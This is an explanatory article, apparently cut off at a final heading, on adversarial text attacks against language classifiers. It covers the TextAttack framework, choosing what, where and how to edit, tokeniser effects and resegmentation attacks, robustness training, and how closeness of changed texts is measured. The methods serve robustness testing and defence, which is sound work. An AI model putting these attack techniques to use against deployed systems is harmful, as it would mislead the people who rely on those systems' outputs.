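# Choosing What, Where, When and How to Change a Text in Adversarial Attacks

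## Adversarial text and the four choices behind it

An adversarial text is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a language model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it the same way. The idea came from image recognition. In 2013 researchers showed that well-chosen noise too faint to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had previously recognised correctly. But two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They therefore require that the change fool the model and satisfy a set of linguistic constraints, such as preserving the meaning or grammar.

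One of their examples is a ten-word film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The researchers had trained BERT, a model Google released in 2018, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It correctly labelled this one negative. When "film" became "films", it labelled the review positive, although the text still advises against watching. This review is the running example from here on.

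If the attacker had changed "Skip" to "See", the model's answer would probably have flipped too, but "positive" would have been correct. The property that separates the two cases is usually called *validity*. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines a changed text as valid if people give it the same class label as the original. The wider term "adversarial example" also covers inputs that somebody writes from scratch to mislead a model, which raise different questions because they have no original to stay close to.

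Most people who build adversarial texts do so to test models, because accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't show how small a change can make a correct answer wrong. Developers can also add the changed texts to the training data. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) did this in *TextAttack*, the paper behind an open-source Python library of the same name, with a small sentiment classifier that scored 77.3% on unchanged reviews. Under a synonym-swapping attack called TextFooler, its accuracy fell to 2.2%. After training on TextFooler's output, it scored 29.6% under the same attack, but its accuracy on unchanged reviews dropped to 61.9%. The classifier was an LSTM, a type of network that was already old in 2020, so the figures are dated, but they show that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary text.

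The European Union is adding a legal reason to test. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, which covers the AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems need measures against. According to an annotated edition of *Article 15*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

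### The victim model and what the attacker can see

The victim model is the model whose answer the changed text is meant to turn wrong. In the simplest case it is a classifier: it takes a text and returns a probability for each class. Attackers care about these probabilities because they show progress before the answer flips. Suppose the victim gives the original review a probability of 0.95 for "negative". An edit that lowers this to 0.70 leaves the answer unchanged, yet it was a useful edit, and another one may finish the job. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, turn this into a score:

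score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

Here x′ is the changed text, y is the correct class of the original, and F_y(x′) is the victim model's probability for that class. In the invented example above, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.30. With two classes, the predicted class changes once the score passes 0.5.

A query is one call to the victim model to see its output. Queries take time and often cost money, and Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a proxy for running time.

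An attacker with black-box access sees only the victim model's outputs, so the only way to learn the effect of an edit is to try it. An attacker with white-box access can also compute gradients, which estimate how the model's error would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Roth, Gao and colleagues explain in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of the field, that one backward pass through the model then gives a rough forecast for many edits at once. The forecast assumes that the error changes almost linearly around the original text and that the rest of the text stays fixed. They note that neither assumption usually holds, but searches that rely on the forecast tend to succeed anyway.

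The standard measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked texts for which it found a valid change that produces a wrong answer. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film reviews, an LSTM as the victim model and a misspelling attack called DeepWordBug. The model misclassified 43 reviews before the attack, so the success rate excludes them. Of the remaining 157, the attack succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. The two percentages have different denominators, so readers comparing papers need to know which one each paper reports.

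A success rate also depends on which altered texts count as valid. When Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The rate fell because bad paraphrases no longer counted as successes, not because the victim model was stronger.

### The four parts of an attack

Published attacks are more alike than they look. *TextAttack*, by Morris and colleagues, divides them into four components, and researchers have kept to that division since.

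The *goal function* determines whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, the goal may be to produce any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong class (a targeted attack). With only two classes, as in the film review, these goals are the same.

The *transformation* generates possible changes to a text, for instance every version in which a synonym replaces one word. It does not check whether the changes are any good.

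The *constraints* do this. Each is a yes-or-no test that compares the original and changed texts. One constraint may require a replacement to have the same part of speech as the old word, and another may require that no more than a fifth of the words change. Some constraints apply before the attack changes anything. For example, all the attacks in the original library leave stop words such as "the" and "and" alone.

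The search space is the set of all changed texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. The *search method* queries the victim model with texts from this set, looking for one that meets the goal.

TextFooler and DeepWordBug show how the parts combine. TextFooler replaces words with near neighbours in a space of word meanings, and its constraints check part of speech and closeness of meaning. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps and substitutes characters, under a limit on edit distance (the number of single-character changes). Both use the same search method, which ranks the words by importance and edits them from the top of the list down. To aim TextFooler at a translation model, a researcher only has to write a new goal function.

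This division is still in use. TextAttack listed 16 attacks in this form in 2020 and now lists 24, with a warning against comparing them in their default form because their constraints differ. Attacks have also spread to new targets. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces word-swapping attacks from text classifiers to the models that rank search results, and argues that many attacks researchers study separately share a structure.

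### What, where, how and when

Whoever builds an adversarial text has four things to choose, and they do not line up one to one with the four components.

| Choice | What it settles | Components involved | In the film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | The level: character, subword, word or sentence | Transformation | A word |
| Where | The position, including gaps where something can go in | Search method, within limits set by the constraints | The third word, "film" |
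| How | The operation (replace, insert, delete, swap) and the replacement | Transformation proposes, constraints filter, search method picks | Replace with "films" |
| When | The order of edits, the moment of re-ranking, the stopping point | Search method, with the goal function as its stop signal | One edit, then stop |

Most surveys sort attacks by "what" they change. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026), for example, lists the character, word, token and sentence levels. An attack could change the review at each level as follows.

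| Level | Changed review | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Skip the flim and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd. | Two neighbouring letters swap places |
| Subword | Skip the film and buy the philip glass audiotrack cd. | "audio" replaces the piece "sound" |
| Word | Skip the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd. | "films" replaces "film" |
| Sentence | Don't bother with the film, get the philip glass soundtrack cd instead. | A paraphrase replaces the whole sentence |

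Only the word edit has a published result. The other three are illustrations and might all fail against a given victim. The subword edit also assumes a tokeniser (the program that cuts a text into the model's input symbols) that splits "soundtrack" into "sound" and "track", which not every tokeniser does.

The published edit shows that levels overlap. "Films" differs from "film" by one added letter, so a character attack could have produced the same text. The level is the unit that the attacker's program edits, and a reader can't always identify it from the finished text. It still matters to the attacker, because a program that swaps words would never produce "flim", and one that swaps neighbouring letters would never produce "films".

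"Where" is the choice of positions to edit. An attacker with a fixed number of edits wants to make them at the positions that matter to the victim model's answer. "How" is the choice among the candidates at each position, meaning the permitted replacements or insertions. The two choices depend on each other, because a position may look important but have no candidate that meets the constraints. For example, "philip" has no synonym.

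"When" has no settled meaning in the literature. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), the "when-to-attack" problem is choosing the time steps at which to disturb a program that acts in a sequence of situations. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) deals with streaming speech, where the attacker must choose when to emit the noise before the rest of the sentence has arrived. In security taxonomies, timing refers to the stage of a system's life at which an attack occurs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks partly on this basis, and *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) likewise separates poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a model learns from, from evasion attacks, which change the input to a finished model. All the attacks covered here are evasion attacks.

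A written review doesn't change while the attacker works on it, so none of these kinds of timing applies. "When" here means the order of edits, along with two related decisions. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) comes closest to this meaning, naming two core problems for a word-level attack: how to select candidate words and how to determine the order of substitution. The first related decision is whether to rank the positions again after an edit, since a changed text may have different weak points. The second is when to stop. Most attacks stop as soon as the answer flips or no permitted edit is left, and a tester may also set a budget of edits or queries.

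### Why the choices need a method

With a ten-word review and a fast computer, one might hope to try everything. Yoo and colleagues give the count that rules this out. Suppose a text has W words and each word has T candidates. Every word then has T + 1 options, because the attacker can also leave it alone. The options multiply across the words, and one combination, the one that changes nothing, is the original. The number of changed texts is therefore

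(T + 1)^W − 1

The film review, with 10 words and 5 candidates for each, has 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175 possible altered versions. Testing them all at a hundred queries a second would take a week. The reviews in the DeepWordBug test averaged about 19 words. A 20-word review has roughly 3.7 million billion altered versions, which would take over a million years to test at the same rate.

The formula is a simplification because it counts only replacements, at most one per word, and ignores the constraints. If the attack leaves stop words alone ("the" occurs twice and "and" once), the review has seven editable words and the count falls to 6^7 − 1 = 279,935. The count rises if the attack changes characters instead of words. The review has 43 letters, and if any of the other 25 letters may replace each one, there are about 7 × 10^60 changed texts, nearly all of them gibberish.

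Limiting the number of edits reduces the number of texts to check more than anything else does. The number of texts with exactly k changed words is C(W, k) × T^k, where C(W, k) is the number of ways to pick k positions out of W. One edit to the film review gives 50 texts and two edits give another 1,125, all of which a tester can check in seconds. But a limit helps less as texts grow. Changing exactly four words, or 2% of the text, in a 200-word review with five candidates per word can produce over 40 billion texts.

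So attackers search by rule of thumb. The DeepWordBug attack on film reviews needed 32.7 queries on average to find a successful change, a tiny fraction of the number of texts its transformation could produce. Yoo and colleagues note that such a heuristic search does not guarantee the best solution. It can also miss a valid adversarial text. When an attack fails on a review, the search found nothing within its budget, but a better search may still fool the model. An attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on how often the victim model can be fooled within a given search space.

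## What to change and how: characters, subwords, words and sentences

The level of an attack determines both the size of the search space and how each edit changes the victim model's input. A tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model receives a number for each piece. Changing one letter can therefore alter several of these numbers, while replacing a whole word may alter only one.

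### How a tokeniser cuts up a text

The pieces are subword tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way to choose them. Developers start with a vocabulary of single characters, then repeatedly merge the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large collection of text, adding each merged piece to the vocabulary until it reaches a chosen size. GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Llama 3 (2024) has about 128,000. Common words usually become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces.

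Llama 3's tokeniser cuts the opening of a school science question into 14 tokens:

L | ich | ens | are | symb | iotic | organisms | made | of | green | algae | and | fungi | .

Eight of the ten words are single tokens, while "lichens" takes three and "symbiotic" takes two. The tokeniser cuts words by frequency rather than grammar, so a piece like "ich" means nothing by itself. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and starts all its later computation from these lists. The tokeniser always cuts a given text the same way, which is called the standard segmentation.

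### Following an edit into the tokens

| Level | Operations | Sources of candidates | Usual effect on the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Insert, delete, replace or swap characters | An alphabet, neighbouring keys, lists of misspellings, look-alike characters | Several new tokens take the place of one |
| Subword | Replace, insert or delete a token | The model's vocabulary | One token changes |
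| Word | Replace, insert or delete a word | A thesaurus, word embeddings, a masked language model | Often one token replaces one |
| Sentence | Paraphrase a sentence or add one | A paraphrasing program, a language model, a human writer | A paraphrase changes most tokens, an added sentence none of the old ones |

*Characters.* Many vocabularies hold "assembly" as one token. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), a typist adds an "s", and the tokeniser splits "asssembly" into "ass" and "sembly", neither of which is related to the word's meaning. BPE builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps intermediate pieces such as "sembly" in the vocabulary even if they rarely occur on their own in the training text.

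*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this effect across five families of tokenisers. At a noise rate of 10%, one replaced character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The paper also reports that, at equal rates, character noise disturbs the tokens four to ten times as much as word noise. Part of this gap arises because a text has several times as many characters as words, so the same rate produces more character edits. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokeniser choice, found that tokenisers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such noise than those with smaller pieces.

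If broken tokens cause the damage, a model that reads single characters should lose less performance. Tao and colleagues tested this by training one such model, CANINE, and three subword models to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of the characters corrupted, CANINE kept 70% of its performance, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When they deleted words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, report similar resilience in models that process text as an image and so have no tokens to break. These models were less accurate on clean English, however.

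Random typos can do little harm to a subword model. In the *LiteToken* tests, misspellings lowered the accuracy of Qwen-3-8B by 1.78% and that of the larger Qwen-3-32B by 0.98%. An attacker would do more damage with the same number of edits by trying many misspellings and keeping the most harmful ones.

*Words.* In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) changed "experienced" to "skilled" in a one-star review that said a business needed to hire experienced sales staff, and BERT's rating went from one star to five. If both words are in the vocabulary, the edit replaces one token with another and leaves the rest of the sequence the same. Tao and colleagues found that, for the same number of changed tokens, a word edit moved a model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit.

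*Sentences.* If an attacker adds "I saw it on a Tuesday." after the film review, the review's own tokens keep their order and embeddings. The answer can still change, because the model combines information from all the tokens before it classifies the text. A paraphrase, by contrast, may replace nearly every token while keeping the meaning the same.

*Subwords.* The attacker edits the token sequence directly, for example by replacing "iotic" and keeping "symb", and then converts the result back into text. The change from "soundtrack" to "audiotrack" in the film review is an edit of this kind.

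### Where the candidates come from

When Roth and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, it was still an open problem how best to build the set of candidates for a position before the constraints filter it.

The simplest source of character edits is an alphabet, where any letter, digit or punctuation mark may replace any character. This gives the attacker the most freedom but ignores meaning, so such attacks rely on making few edits. To make changes look like honest mistakes, an attacker can instead use neighbouring keys on a keyboard or common misspellings such as "acheive", which researchers have collected from Wikipedia and document edit histories. An attacker can also use look-alikes, such as "l" for "I", "d" for "cl", or an accented letter for a plain one. Roth and colleagues note that these are either almost invisible or very obvious, depending on the font.

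Chinese has roughly a hundred times as many candidate characters as English, so it needs different sources of substitutes. Wang and colleagues used characters that look similar or sound the same, and allowed fewer than six same-sounding candidates for each character to keep the search manageable.

Subword edits use tokens from the victim model's vocabulary. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) includes the random version, in which any token may replace any other with equal probability. Llama 3 has about 128,000 candidates for each position, most of which would turn the text into nonsense.

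The oldest source of replacement words is a thesaurus. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms, and HowNet describes words by small units of meaning, so that words with the same units can replace each other. Neither shows which sense a writer intended. For example, Wang and colleagues note that WordNet lists "exploitation" as a synonym for "use" as a noun and "practice" for "use" as a verb. They kept only synonyms with the word's most frequent part of speech. They also left out WordNet's broader and narrower terms, which can lead to replacements as odd as "rank" for "fifth". Other forms of the same word, such as "films" for "film", are safer replacements, but there are far fewer of them.

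Word embeddings offer more candidates. They place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and an attack takes a word's nearest neighbours or all words within a set distance. Antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" also occur in similar contexts, so they can end up close together too. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings corrected by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. Each word still has only one embedding, even if it has several senses.

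Wang and colleagues dealt with this by giving each use of a word its own representation. They collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word, ran them through BERT and stored the results. The neighbours of "experienced" include "skilled" and "trained" when it is an adjective, and "saw" and "encountered" when it is a verb.

A masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text around them, can propose candidates suited to a particular sentence. Attacks usually hide the word and take the model's top predictions for the gap. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, get their candidates from BERT's predictions, and BAE can also insert a predicted word next to an existing one. Roth and colleagues consider these candidates better than those from a thesaurus or embeddings, because they fit the context and are seldom rare words. They are slower to generate, because the attack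 has to run another large model and cannot reuse a word's candidates in the next text.

But a word that fits the context can still reverse the meaning, as when "See" replaces "Skip" in the film review, so the constraints have to rule out such replacements.

Candidates for sentence edits can come from a paraphrasing program, a language model asked to reword the text, or a human writer. Added sentences must not give a reader any reason to change the label.

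### Where the levels overlap

A character attack can turn one word into another instead of breaking it into subwords. For example, changing one letter of "film" can make a review begin "Skip the firm". Because "firm" is common enough to be a single token in most vocabularies, the victim model receives an ordinary word substitution. A spelling checker that only looks words up in a dictionary would not flag "firm". A synonym-based attack would never produce this substitution, because "firm" has nothing to do with films.

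When a word is a single token, as "algae" is in Llama 3, word and subword attacks can both replace it, and they differ only in the candidates they consider. A word attack would choose another word, while a subword attack could choose any token in the vocabulary, including "iotic". "Lichens" is three tokens, so a subword attack can change "ich" alone, but a word attack has to replace all three.

A subword attack can also produce a token sequence that no typed text would produce. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, give the example of "probable", a single token that someone could also write as "prob" followed by "able". Anyone who types the word gets the single token. In the notation of Steger and colleagues, τ turns text into tokens and κ turns tokens back into text. A text x always survives the round trip:

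κ(τ(x)) = x

A token sequence v may change when it is converted to text and tokenised again, because τ(κ(v)) = v holds only if v is the standard segmentation of its text. An attacker who can submit only text should therefore convert the edited tokens to text, tokenise it again and test the result. Otherwise the attack may appear to succeed with tokens that can't be produced by entering text. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can feed in the tokens directly, so they don't have this problem.

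*Resegmentation* deliberately exploits this gap by changing the tokens while keeping the characters the same. Llama 3's tokeniser treats "energy" as one token, but its vocabulary also allows "ener" + "gy" or "e" + "n" + "ergy". A word of n letters can be cut in n − 1 places, so it has at most 2^(n−1) segmentations, which is 32 for "energy" and 512 for "revolution". The real number is lower because the vocabulary doesn't contain every piece.

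Changing only how a text is split into tokens leaves the text identical, so the edit distance is zero, every reader would give it the same label, and no constraint on the text can reject it. Strictly speaking, the result isn't an adversarial text, and the attack requires access to the tokens. It is useful to researchers because a typo changes both the letters and how they are split into tokens, and this attack separates the two effects.

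Jain and colleagues compared typos with resegmentation, which splits the same text into different tokens, in OLMo-2 7B at successive stages of training. They measured how far each change moved the model's internal state at the end of a prompt. In all layers except the last, both shifts shrank during training but did not disappear. In the last layer, the average shift grew. The model had partly learned to treat different ways of splitting a text alike, although its developers had not trained it to do so.

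### How models rebuild words from single characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind this tolerance. They split four sets of multiple-choice questions on science and common sense into single-character tokens, the most extreme resegmentation, and gave them to three models from 2024 without extra training.

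To see whether a model rebuilds the original words, they translated its internal state at each character back into vocabulary entries and kept the five best matches. The recovery score for a layer is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

where T is the set of distinct tokens in the standard segmentation and P is the set of all the matches found in that layer. The table gives the range across the four test sets, with each model's best layer for the recovery score.

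| Model | Accuracy, standard segmentation | Change with single characters | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% to 96.8% | −3.5 to −7.8 points | 95.7% to 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3% to 95.6% | −2.3 to −9.1 points | 51.1% to 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.9% to 88.6% | −30.8 to −35.8 points | 55.9% to 71.2% |

A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the recovered words. To test this, Yang and colleagues took the internal state at each word's characters and subtracted the part that corresponded to the word's original token. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards, but starting in later layers made little difference, presumably because the model had already used the information.

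They also blocked the attention between characters of the same word, which stops the model from combining them. In one example, they asked for the capital of France, spelled out in single characters. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When they blocked attention only among the letters of "France", that probability fell to 0.18, and "Rome" came next at 0.17. The model still recognized a question about a capital city but could no longer identify the country.

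The interventions are good evidence that these models rebuild words and depend on the rebuilt words. But the recovery score is a poor predictor of which model will lose the least accuracy. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen on every test set and lost far more accuracy. Mistral-7B, an older model, had a recovery pattern similar to Qwen's and lost 58.4 points on the easier science questions. Within the Qwen family, larger models lost much less on the same questions: 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion.

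So breaking a word into pieces may not be enough to fool a capable model. Yang and colleagues kept every letter correct, whereas a typo also gives the model wrong letters to rebuild the word from. Long words may be better targets against some models, since Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters.

### Whether training on random segmentations helps

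If models struggle with unfamiliar segmentations, developers could train them on more varied ones. Steger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Language Game, a set of multiple-choice questions about letters and words, such as which of four words ends in "o". They trained one version on only standard segmentations and the others on random ones.

They made the random segmentations in several ways. StochasTok, an existing method, repeatedly picks a random token and splits it in two. Their own method, Uniform-K, picks with equal probability from all segmentations at a given distance from the standard one, and can also cut across the old token boundaries. They then tested each version on standard and random segmentations.

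| Fine-tuning | Splits per token in training | Accuracy, standard segmentation | Change with random segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

Half a split per token was enough to remove nearly all of the loss, with no cost to ordinary accuracy. But random segmentations are a mild test. Steger and colleagues also ran an attack that starts from the standard segmentation and repeatedly moves to the nearby one that most favours a wrong answer. It maximises

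max z_c(v) − z_y(v)

where z_y(v) is the probability of the right answer given the segmentation v, and the maximum runs over the wrong answers c. The accuracy of the model with standard fine-tuning fell from 94% to 6.1%. With Uniform-K it fell to 69.6%, a large improvement that still leaves the attacker plenty of successes.

The range of segmentations used in training seems to explain much of the difference between the methods. StochasTok cannot split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because it splits one token into two at each step and the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution". In a follow-up experiment with stronger attacks, methods that could produce more segmentations were more robust. Sampling the same segmentations more evenly made no significant difference.

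Results on Language Game overstate the problem, since its questions depend on the letters inside words. In a separate test, Steger and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning it. Random splits in the question lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 72.3% on Language Game, but only from 78.2% to 73.8% on the easier science questions. Adding random splits to the worked examples raised its accuracy on the split questions to 80.7% on Language Game and 76.0% on the science questions.

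The paper also derives a bound, which grows with √k, on how far k token changes can move a model's output. The proof treats each change as one token replacing another in the same place. A split adds a token and shifts every later token, so the bound probably does not cover resegmentation.

The main results also don't establish that this training protects against typos, because the test texts kept their spelling. The evidence on typos comes from a model with only 50 million parameters, which Steger and colleagues trained from scratch and tested on questions from TokSuite. Training with random splits raised its accuracy on questions with keyboard errors from 29.3% to 41.5%, but lowered its accuracy on questions with contractions from 58.5% to 41.5% and its overall accuracy from 37.5% to 36.2%. The percentages for keyboard errors are consistent with a set of just 41 questions, which would make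 the gain five more correct answers.

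## How large a change is: edit distance, meaning and human judgement

An adversarial text has to stay close to the original, and four automatic measures of closeness are common: edit distance, the share of words changed, the similarity of sentence embeddings, and perplexity. Which of two changes counts as smaller often depends on the measure, and none of the four directly measures whether a person would still give the text the same label.

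### Four automatic measures

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, define it step by step. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both begin with the same character, remove it from each and continue. Otherwise

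d(S, S′) = 1 + min{ d(S₋, S′₋), d(S₋, S′), d(S, S′₋) }

where S₋ is the text S without its first character. The three options correspond to a replacement, a deletion and an insertion. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo" (one deletion), "Hallo" (one replacement) and "Helloo" (one insertion), and at distance 2 from "Haloo".

Edit distance can be computed without another model, and it defines an exact set of nearby texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a model k-robust at a text if its prediction stays the same for every text within edit distance k. BERT is not 1-robust at the film review, because a single insertion, from "film" to "films", changes its prediction. But edit distance ignores meaning. Replacing "Skip" with "See" takes three edits and reverses the review's advice, while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five and preserves it.

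*The share of words changed* is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the text. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call it the perturbation rate in *LBA*, a paper on attacks with few queries. Attackers often set a limit on it. It counts every changed word equally, so replacing "Skip" with "See" counts the same as replacing "film" with "films". It also has no obvious value for a paraphrase, because the old and new words don't pair up.

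*Embedding similarity* is an attempt to measure meaning. A sentence encoder, a model trained for the purpose, turns each text into a list of numbers. If u and v are the lists for the original and the changed text, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two sentence vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The encoders that produce these vectors only approximate human judgement. On a standard test of sentence similarity, scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings, according to Morris and colleagues. A version of BERT trained for the task reached 0.865.

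An antonym can pass an embedding similarity check. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a negative review, and BERT's prediction changed from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. The new text met TextFooler's limits on both word and sentence similarity. Two sentences that share a topic and nearly all their words tend to get similar embeddings, even if the one word that differs determines the label.

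*Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a language model, often GPT-2. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. Suppose a text has 12 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/50. The perplexity is 50. If a typo then breaks one token into two that each have a probability of 1/10,000, it rises to about 113. In a text of 200 tokens, the same typo would raise it only to about 53, so a limit on perplexity is much stricter for short texts.

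Perplexity measures the fluency of a single text without comparing it with the original. "See the film" and "Skip the film" are equally fluent but have opposite meanings. Guo and colleagues therefore score quality as a weighted sum of four terms: the rise in perplexity over the original, embedding similarity, the share of words changed and a check for new grammatical errors. As printed, the perplexity term grows when the text becomes less fluent, so its weight would have to be negative. Any such sum also depends on how heavily fluency is weighted against similarity, and this choice matters even more when a single measure has to cover several levels.

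### The film review under each measure

The table gives the measures for the four edits of the film review, for the added sentence from the previous section, and for "See", which is not a valid change. The first two columns of figures are exact. The other two depend on the encoder and the language model, and all but one of their entries are expected rather than measured values.

| Change | Edit distance | Words changed | Embedding similarity | Perplexity |
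|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word: "films" for "film" | 1 | 10% | At least 0.98 | Little change |
| Character: "flim" for "film" | 2 | 10% | Depends on how the encoder handles the broken word | Sharp rise |
| Subword: "audiotrack" for "soundtrack" | 5 | 10% | High | Some rise |
| Sentence: paraphrase | 31 | 30% or 60% | High | Little change |
| Sentence: "I saw it on a Tuesday." added | 23 | 0% | Somewhat lower | Little change |
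| Invalid: "See" for "Skip" | 3 | 10% | Probably high | Little change |

The 0.98 figure comes from the attack that produced "films", which rejected anything below that value. The paraphrase has two values for words changed because three of the ten original words disappear, but turning one version into the other takes six edits (word insertions, deletions and replacements). The added sentence scores 0% because every original word is still there.

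The character edit is far smaller than the paraphrase when measured by edit distance. The paraphrase is probably the smaller change when measured by perplexity, because it is ordinary English and "flim" is not. The share of words changed is the same for the character, subword and word edits.

Edit distance usually rates typos as smaller changes than synonyms, because a typo changes only a few characters and a synonym usually shares few letters with the word it replaces. The word edit "films" is an exception. It is one edit from "film", whereas the typo "flim" is two, because this definition counts a swap of two letters as two edits. Edit distance and embedding similarity also rank real attacks differently. On news articles, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that DeepWordBug's misspelled texts were on average 11.75 edits from the originals, against 53.18 for TextFooler's synonyms, but TextFooler's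 texts had the higher embedding similarity, 0.84 against 0.78.

None of the four measures reliably rejects "See", because it is a small edit to one word and leaves the text fluent and on the same topic. Researchers have to ask people to find out how often attacks make changes like this.

### What readers think of the changed texts

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge each one. The workers saw the original and changed texts side by side and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, another synonym attack.

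The wording of the question put to human judges affects their ratings. Earlier studies asked how "similar" the two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, so those studies had much the same weakness as the sentence encoders.

The tightened version of TextFooler mentioned earlier takes its limits from human answers. It raises the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole sentences and adds a grammar checker. The average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 across three sets of reviews. With all three limits, the attack succeeded on 10.6% of the film reviews. Removing the word limit raised this to 52.9%, removing the sentence limit to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check to 11.6%. So most of the successes that the new limits prevented came from overly loose word swaps, and few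 came from bad grammar.

But a change can alter a text's meaning without altering its label. For a sentiment classifier, "a good film" and "a great film" are both positive. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* asked 378 participants to label film and business reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. The study tested nine word-level attacks, and each participant saw a mixture of original and changed reviews. Participants also said whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. The table groups the attacks by where they get their candidate words.

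| Source of candidates | Attacks | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked language model | BAE, CLARE, BERT-Attack | 55.4% to 71.1% | 50.6% to 63.9% |
| HowNet | PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| WordNet | PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| Word embeddings | FGA, IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler | 84.2% to 87.5% | 46.5% to 63.9% |
| All nine attacks | | 71.86% | 60.33% |
| None (original reviews) | | 88.78% | 21.43% |

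Participants mislabelled 28% of the changed texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the errors. For BAE and CLARE, the error rate was close to the 50% that guessing between two classes would give. Readers had little idea of the original sentiment, probably because words from a masked language model can reverse the meaning. The nine attacks also differ in their constraints and search methods, so where an attack gets its candidate words may not fully explain the differences in error rate.

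The study casts doubt on two of the automatic measures, the number of changed words and perplexity. The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether readers gave the right label, although texts with more changes looked more suspicious. Capping the share of words changed may therefore make a text look more natural without making it more valid. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that BAE's changed film reviews were more fluent than TextFooler's, with an average perplexity of 287 against 431. Yet readers in the human study labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, against 55.4% of BAE's. The two studies used different victim models and settings, but the gap is large.

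Automatic grammar checks also give different results from human readers. A checker found errors in 17.7% of the changed texts, while participants who saw both versions said 40.6% contained new errors.

### Two figures that need care

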